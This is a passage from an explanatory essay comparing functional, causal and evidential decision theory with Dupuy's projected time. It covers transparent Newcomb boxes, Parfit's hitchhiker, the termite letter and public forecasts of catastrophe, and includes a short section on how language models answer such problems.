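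Dupuy faces the same difficulty only after the choice, since on his view both choices are possible while you deliberate. In FDT, by contrast, the output was necessary all along, and the chooser just did not know it. A reader of Carlsmith made the same complaint about Carlsmith's twins, arguing that if you may dismiss the case in which they choose differently as impossible, one of the two cases in which they choose alike is impossible too.

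Schwarz suggested supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who takes one box. This simpler supposition is contingent, since such agents could exist, and it would remove most of the difficulty. Dupuy's own counterfactual is close to it. But another of Schwarz's points is worse for Dupuy than for FDT. Like Lewis, Schwarz thinks that counterfactuals, as ordinarily read, hold the past fixed, so if the opaque box is empty, you would get nothing by taking only that box. He therefore advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about ordinary counterfactuals and present FDT as a rule about what to suppose when choosing. They could do this and keep their theory, but Dupuy could not, because projected time is itself a claim about how the past would have differed.

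FDT does not require a fixed future. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. In their version, Death predicts people from detailed observation of the world, escaping him is worth a million dollars, and the journey costs $1,000. A causal reasoner has a reason to switch cities whichever one she expects to be in. An FDT reasoner sees that Death will be wherever she is, so she stays in Damascus and keeps the $1,000.

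So far this resembles the fate of Oedipus, which Dupuy uses to illustrate projected time. But Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the traveller a truly random coin for a dollar. Death cannot predict it, so a traveller who uses it to choose a city has an even chance of living, and an FDT reasoner buys it. The coin would be useless against an essential predictor like Plantinga's God, because God would know how it would land. Whether the traveller is doomed depends on how Death makes his predictions, not on a general truth about the future. Someone can therefore take one box, for reasons close to Dupuy's, and still think that the future is open.

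### Verdicts that look plainly wrong

Schwarz finds some of FDT's recommendations "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will keep a secret that would ruin you in return for a single payment of one dollar, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. FDT advises you not to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it.

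MacAskill's example is harsher. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one costs 100 dollars. The left one is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take the right box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation.

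FDT recommends the left box. For someone who has not yet seen the bomb, a policy of taking the left box saves 100 dollars almost every time, at a one in 10²⁴ risk of a terrible death. That is worthwhile for anyone who values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that the person choosing has already seen the bomb. He proposes a principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, on which anyone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

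Demski replied that the problem gives odds, so judging a policy by them is legitimate. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how people come to be in it, and then judge a theory by how its followers fare overall. Another commenter asked what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, taking the left box was the obvious choice for her, and you can take the right one without harming your policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rules this out by specifying that the predictor considered exactly the situation you are in.

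The same essay tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that they ask different questions. Academic decision theorists ask which act is rational now, while FDT's supporters ask what it would have been good to commit oneself to beforehand. On this reading, the person who takes the bomb chooses badly by the ordinary standard but is being loyal to her past self. This makes the dispute easier to understand, but it gives up the claim Yudkowsky and Soares most wanted to defend, that the act itself is rational.

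The bomb case as MacAskill describes it does not count against Dupuy, because an essential predictor never makes the mistake that would let somebody take the left box and die. But Dupuy's reasoning still violates the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, since in the assurance game Mary takes 1 when she knows that she could have 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT largely on the grounds that people who follow it tend to end up richer. Schwarz points out that this depends on how the results are compared. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer letters, but someone might also set out to punish them. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, but admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is also unfair,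 because the payoff depends on something the chooser cannot affect.

Schwarz gives one example in which FDT seems to do worse even over the long run. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man might never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Following FDT, he therefore has the child and is miserable, as his father was. One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepted the verdict that winning agents would have the child. Dupuy need not accept it, because the father did not predict the son's choice, and nothing guarantees that the father would have chosen differently if the son had.

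Schwarz thinks that anyone building an agent for our world could get most of the benefits of functional decision theory by other means. A causal reasoner who cares about her twin will cooperate with her, and one who is proud enough will refuse blackmail. MacAskill thinks that a causal decision theorist can recommend becoming a trustworthy person while holding that some of that person's acts are mistakes. Both proposals would also achieve much of what Dupuy's ethics achieves in the assurance game, without any unusual view of the past.

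Two of MacAskill's other objections concern the idea of a shared function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the sign means there, and he thinks that nothing in the machine determines this. He also argues that FDT must change its advice abruptly somewhere along a series of cases that runs from a gene to a full predictor. The first objection does not apply to Dupuy, who says nothing about functions, and it is least troubling for exact copies of a program, which use the same symbols in the same way. The second is worse for Dupuy, because his argument changes as soon as a predictor stops being infallible, however small the chance of error.

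### How language models answer

The researchers who worked on these theories expected AI systems to face problems like Newcomb's, and people can now ask these systems what they would do. In December 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about such problems. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) recounts their finding that the language models most inclined to take one box also tended to reason better about decision theory and score higher on general tests of ability.

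Later tests were less divided. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested took one box. The 2026 post repeated the exercise with newer models and added the smoker. As its title indicates, the models took one box and smoked. (A "thirder" holds one of the two main positions on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability.)

FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking. Dupuy's counterfactual with an essential predictor and Ahmed's version of EDT give the same answers, so a model's answers alone cannot show which theory, if any, it uses. The 2025 post warns that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produce its answer. In the post's pilot tests, models cooperated with a twin less often than they took one box. The two problems have the same structure, so a system applying a single principle should treat them alike. These models may instead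 have learned the popular answer to Newcomb's problem.

DTBench is a larger set of questions from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and 130 ask for the model's own views, such as whether to take one box. Epoch AI's chart covers only the 407 with correct answers, so a high score on it shows that a model can reason about these problems but not which theory it favours.

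Training can change the preference. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas between twins. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to the better of a model's many attempts at a task. Afterwards, the model favoured CDT more. According to the post, this can happen because training compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's attempts cooperate and each attempt is paired with another at random. With the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares's twins, cooperating earns 600,000 dollars on average and defecting earns 601,000. Defectors always earn 1,000 dollars more than cooperators in the same group, so training favours defection, although a model that always defected would earn 1,000 dollars and one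 that always cooperated would earn a million.

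## What to do when the prediction is announced

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, a prophet of doom publishes his prediction, so people can defy it. Suppose Newcomb's predictor told you its prediction before you chose, and you had decided to do the opposite. If it announced that you would take one box, you would take both, and vice versa. No prediction it announced to you would be true, however well it knew you. Carlsmith concludes that if you hear a supposedly infallible predictor say you will do something, either you will do it or the predictor was not infallible after all.

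Publication also removes the evidence that an evidential reasoner relies on. She takes one box because that choice makes it more probable that the million is there. Once she knows what the box contains, the probability is the same for both choices:

Pr(million | one box, she sees the million) = Pr(million | both boxes, she sees the million) = 1

### The million in plain sight

Gibbard and Harper discussed a version of the problem with a visible million in 1978, and Yudkowsky and Soares take theirs from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. In their version, both boxes are made of glass. The predictor is right 99 times in 100, and it put the million in the second box only if it foresaw that you would leave the 1,000 dollars behind on seeing both boxes full. The rule depends only on what you would do in that one situation, so defying the prediction cannot make it contradictory. Someone who would take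 both boxes if she saw the million, but only the second box if she saw that it was empty, will probably find it empty, because the predictor will have correctly foreseen that she would take both if it were full.

Suppose you see the million. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, as he always does. So does an evidential reasoner, since 1,001,000 dollars is more than 1,000,000 and her choice can tell her nothing more about the box. An FDT reasoner takes one. She uses what she sees only to identify which question her decision function has to answer, namely what to do in front of two full boxes. Then she compares the possible answers, assuming that she would take both boxes if she found the second one empty:

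"one box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

"both boxes": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential reasoner therefore does much better if she cannot see the money. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold, which restores the original problem. On these figures she can expect 990,000 dollars with the blindfold and 11,000 without it, so it would be worth up to 979,000 dollars to her. They think a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something true.

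She needs to be very sure of what is in the box before she switches to taking both. No source calculates how sure, but the answer follows from the evidential formula. Suppose the second box is opaque again, and a friend who looks inside tells her it holds the million. The friend is wrong once in 1,000 times, whatever she chooses. If she takes one box, the million is almost certainly there. If she takes both, the predictor's record counts against the friend's report, and the chance of the million falls to 0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.00099), or about 91 per cent. Taking one box is then worth about 999,990 dollars and taking both about 910,800, so she still takes one. She switches only if the friend is wrong less than about once in 100,000 times.

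The case for taking both boxes is strongest when the money is visible. Someone who sees two full boxes and takes both leaves with 1,000 dollars more than someone who takes only one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people inclined to take both find the million-dollar box empty 99 times in 100. Carlsmith adds that the original problem eventually turns into this one. He imagines the boxes in the attic of a family house. You carry the opaque box downstairs, open it and find the million, while the 1,000 dollars are still in the attic. A one-boxer who goes back for them becomes a two-boxer, and a good predictor would have foreseen this.

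Dupuy and his colleagues do not discuss transparent boxes, but their reasoning implies that you should take only the box with the million if the predictor is essential. Had you taken both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have had only 1,000 dollars. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer. The evidential reasoner agrees with Dupuy's one-boxer while the prediction is secret, but takes both boxes once the million is visible.

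### The hitchhiker in the city

The same disagreement appears in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if he foresees that she will pay him 1,000 dollars in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares value her life at a million dollars. Suppose also that the trip costs the driver 100 dollars, a figure added here to complete his side of the game:

| | The driver gets | The hitchhiker gets |
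|---|---|---|
| He leaves her in the desert | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| He rescues her and she pays | 900 | −1,000 |
| He rescues her and she keeps the money | −100 | 0 |

The driver ranks these outcomes as Peter does in the assurance game, and the hitchhiker ranks them as Mary does. Under the elimination that Fourny and colleagues use, the driver therefore rescues the hitchhiker, and the hitchhiker pays.

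Causal and evidential reasoners would both keep the money, so the driver usually leaves them behind. The evidential reasoner's mistake is the one she makes with the glass boxes: once she knows that she is safe, paying tells her nothing new. An FDT reasoner pays. With a driver who is right 99 times in 100, her sums are:

pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

keep the money: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

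Adding 1,001,000 to each result gives 990,010 and 11,000, the same values as for the glass boxes. The rescue corresponds to the million and the payment to the 1,000 dollars left behind. FDT still recommends paying if the driver is right only 51 times in 100, whereas Dupuy's argument works only if the driver would have been right whatever she did.

Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both glass boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording misleads them, because the story about the boxes makes the spare cash vivid and the story about the driver makes dying vivid. Cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. To remove the moral element, Carlsmith suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious machine whose goal is for its passenger to burn the money, and which destroys itself before she reaches the ATM. The only reason left to burn the money is that the machine rescues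 people who will.

Carlsmith would pay the human driver. In the desert, he would gladly strap on a bomb set to go off if he failed to pay, and he asks why he should not learn to keep the commitment without the bomb. He thinks the remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the payment rational. For Dupuy, the dispute is about more than a word, because Mary must regard betrayal as impossible, not merely as something she once had reason to rule out.

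### A truthful letter about termites

In the first two cases, people who ignore the announced prediction's dependence on them do badly. Levinstein and Soares describe a case in which people do badly by reading too much into the announcement. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her a million dollars. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter. In it, the predictor explains that it wrote to her only because exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay 1,000 dollars on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

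The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky, signing as EY, objects that this is not blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor did not put the termites there and does not threaten to.

An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays. If she pays, the house must be sound and she loses 1,000 dollars, while if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses a million. Her reasoning is correct about what each choice would reveal, but she gains nothing by it. Suppose that the predictor is infallible and that 100 houses in every 10,000 have termites:

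| | 100 houses with termites | 9,900 sound houses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 each | Letter, lose $1,000 each | $10,990 |
| Owners who would refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 each | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

Termites are equally common among owners who would pay and owners who would not. An owner's willingness to pay changes only which houses receive letters, and it costs her 990 dollars on average. Levinstein and Soares put the difference at 1,000 dollars because they also count payments from willing owners of infested houses, who receive no letter. Correcting this does not affect their verdict. The tickle defence does not help the evidential reasoner, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

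Causal reasoners and FDT reasoners both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A causal reasoner thinks that if he paid, he would still have received the letter, and whether the house has termites would not change. He is therefore imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. An FDT reasoner thinks that if she were someone who paid, the letter would have gone out under different conditions, but the house would have been in the same state.

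The title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a set of replies by Soares to questions about the paper, suggests another way to see the mistake. By paying, the owner makes having termites inconsistent with receiving the letter. But the bad outcome is the termites, which she can still have without receiving a letter.

Lewis complained that EDT treats the ostrich as rational. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they think his example, Newcomb's problem, does not prove it, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box. The termite letter is a clearer example because FDT's advice differs from EDT's. An evidential reasoner who saw her own habit clearly would even pay to have her mail burned unread.

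Carlsmith changes one detail, which reverses FDT's verdict. Once a year, a predictor writes to a homeowner to say that it has left her house alone if it foresaw that she would pay, and has given her termites if it foresaw that she would refuse. Her willingness to pay now determines whether she has termites, so paying 1,000 dollars saves her a million. Under EDT and FDT she should pay. A causal reasoner still refuses, because the predictor has already acted by the time he reads the letter, and he gets termites every year. The owner therefore has to ask whether her answer affects the disaster or only its announcement.

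Projected time gives no single answer to the original letter. If the letter depends on the owner's answer, as Newcomb's prediction depends on the choice, she should refuse. If the owner of a sound house had refused, no letter would have come and she would have kept her 1,000 dollars. But if she takes the letter as fixed, only two futures are consistent with it. Either she pays and the house is sound, or she refuses and it has termites. She prefers the first and pays, like the evidential reasoner. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium does not settle this, because Fourny and colleagues exclude chance events from their games, and the termites are a chance event to the owner.

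| | CDT | EDT | FDT | Projected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both glass boxes are full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| The hitchhiker has reached the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| The termite letter has arrived | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse if the letter depends on the answer, pay if it is fixed |

Dupuy asks citizens to treat an announced future as a fixed point of reference. This resembles the second reading of the letter, in which the owner pays for good news.

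### What a believer in the forecast should do

None of these authors applies the three decision theories to a public forecast of catastrophe. The verdicts below are inferences from the theories' rules, and the figures are invented.

In the simplest case, a town council is the only decision-maker and must choose whether to build a dyke. The dyke would cost the town a million dollars and would certainly hold, while a flood would cost it 100 million. If a forecaster tells the council that the town will flood unless it builds, every theory recommends the dyke because it costs less than the flood.

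Suppose instead that he announces flatly that the town will flood. A mayor who believes him, and also believes that a dyke would hold, has to conclude that she will not build one. Under CDT she should build anyway, because building would cause the town to stay dry. FDT gives the same advice. Once she follows this reasoning, she should expect to build the dyke, and so should stop believing that the town will flood.

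An evidential reasoner also builds the dyke if she has the slightest doubt about the prophecy. If she is certain of it, she gives building the dyke a probability of zero and cannot calculate what would follow if she did. Yudkowsky and Soares show the same fault with a choice between $1 and $100. An evidential reasoner who is certain that she will take the $1 cannot consider taking the $100, so she takes the $1. The mayor likewise does nothing, and the town floods as announced. Her certainty fits the outcome, but she had no good reason for it, since only that certainty kept her from building the dyke.

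A citizen of a large country can believe a forecast of doom without this difficulty, because the outcome hardly depends on her. Suppose the country has ten million people, each of whom would lose a million dollars in the catastrophe. If nobody acts, the catastrophe is certain. Each person who acts pays 1,000 dollars and lowers the risk by one in ten million. A forecaster who has correctly allowed for everyone's reaction, including the citizen's, announces a risk of 90 per cent. The citizen thinks 100,000 people will decide as she does. Suppose also, for now, that she cares only about herself.

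- A causal reasoner finds that acting lowers her own expected loss by 10 cents and costs 1,000 dollars, so she does nothing.
- Before the forecast, an evidential reasoner acts, because her acting is a sign that 100,000 people will act. This lowers the risk by one in 100, which is worth 10,000 dollars to her. After the forecast, she does nothing. The forecaster has already counted those people, so the risk is 90 per cent whether or not she acts.
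- An FDT reasoner acts both before and after the forecast. If her way of deciding returned "do nothing", 100,000 people would do nothing and the forecaster would have announced 91 per cent. Acting is worthwhile for her if more than 10,000 people decide as she does.

Caring about other people changes what causal decision theory recommends. If the citizen counts everybody's losses equally, lowering the risk by one in ten million is worth a million dollars, far more than the 1,000 it costs. This ordinary moral reason to act needs no special theory of time. It disappears if she takes the catastrophe as certain whatever she does, because on that assumption she cannot lower the risk. An evidential reasoner loses even this moral reason if she trusts the published figure completely, since she then calculates a 90 per cent risk whether or not she acts.

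Under projected time, the citizen's position depends on whether the country decides collectively. If all ten million people shared an image of the future and acted on it, as Dupuy hopes, they would all pay 1,000 dollars and the risk would be zero, so an honest forecaster could not announce a 90 per cent risk. A citizen who hears that figure and believes it learns that her country is not acting together in this way. The risk would then have been practically the same had she chosen otherwise, so Dupuy's counterfactual gives her no individual reason to pay.

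| | A mayor who hears that the town will flood | A selfish citizen who hears that the risk is 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Build the dyke | Do nothing |
| EDT | Build, unless she is completely certain of the flood | Do nothing |
| FDT | Build the dyke | Act, if more than 10,000 people decide as she does |
| Projected time | Build, since a council that foresaw the flood would prevent it | Do nothing, unless the whole country decides as one |

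None of the theories makes it reasonable to believe the forecast. They rank acts for someone who already has beliefs, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the evidential formula does not specify how she acquired them. The citizen should believe in a 90 per cent risk if the forecaster has a good record and a sound method. A society may also be safer if its members believe in doom, which would be a reason to want them to believe it. But if belief reliably leads people to prevent the disaster, their belief is evidence that it will not happen, and anyone who notices that her neighbours believe should expect to be safe.

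### Reasons to act when the future is fixed

The main objection to doomsaying is that it takes away the reason to act, because people can't prevent the announced disaster if it is part of a fixed future and don't need to if it isn't.

A science-fiction case shows that people may still be able to act after a disaster is predicted. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a story by the philosopher Nikk Effingham in which his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Time cannot change, so the visit and the report cannot be undone. But Effingham's friends could trick him into believing that there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. That would explain the report, and everyone else could live. Effingham thinks this plan would be rational.

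His friends would look for a harmless future that fits the announcement, as the homeowner does when she pays. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal reasoner can consistently keep to his usual advice even when he knows the future. He may look absurd, but that does not make him irrational. He could add that poisoning a time traveller would explain the report but would not disarm any missiles. A citizen facing a climate forecast has even fewer options, since she cannot make the forecast come true harmlessly.

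Dupuy's first reply is that a fixed future can still depend on what people do, as it does for the group he describes, whose members agree to hold their future fixed while they decide. This answers the second half of the objection, because if the disaster is not coming, the reason may be that people acted. It also works well for a future that people want, such as the growth that the French planners announced. But when the future is a disaster, people who follow the agreement have to hold fixed what they want to change.

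His second answer is that the disaster is both fated and accidental. In *Enlightened Doomsaying*, Dupuy attributes this thought to ordinary people, who feel after a tragedy that it was bound to happen, but do not think it inevitable until it happens. He finds the same attitude in literature, in Oedipus's killing of his father and in Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, whose hero Meursault kills a man under the blazing sun in Algiers. Dupuy thinks citizens should imagine themselves after the disaster, looking back on it as both necessary and improbable.

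This answer leaves the citizen with a dilemma. If the disaster becomes necessary only when it happens, then while she is deciding, it may or may not come, and she has only the reason to act that ordinary prevention already gave her. If it is necessary beforehand, she has no reason to act. Looking back from an imagined future may make the danger easier to believe in, but it does not give her a new reason to act.

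Dupuy's third answer is to include the disaster in the announced future, but with a tiny weight. His best illustration is the Cold War, when he says the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "We lucked out." Dupuy asks whether the near misses protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent. He says good news should "contain" the disaster in both senses of the word, by including it and by holding it back.

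The suggestion is psychologically plausible, but the history would look the same if McNamara were right. It also fits badly with projected time. A near miss frightens people because they think the missiles could really have been launched, but in projected time an event that never happens was never possible.
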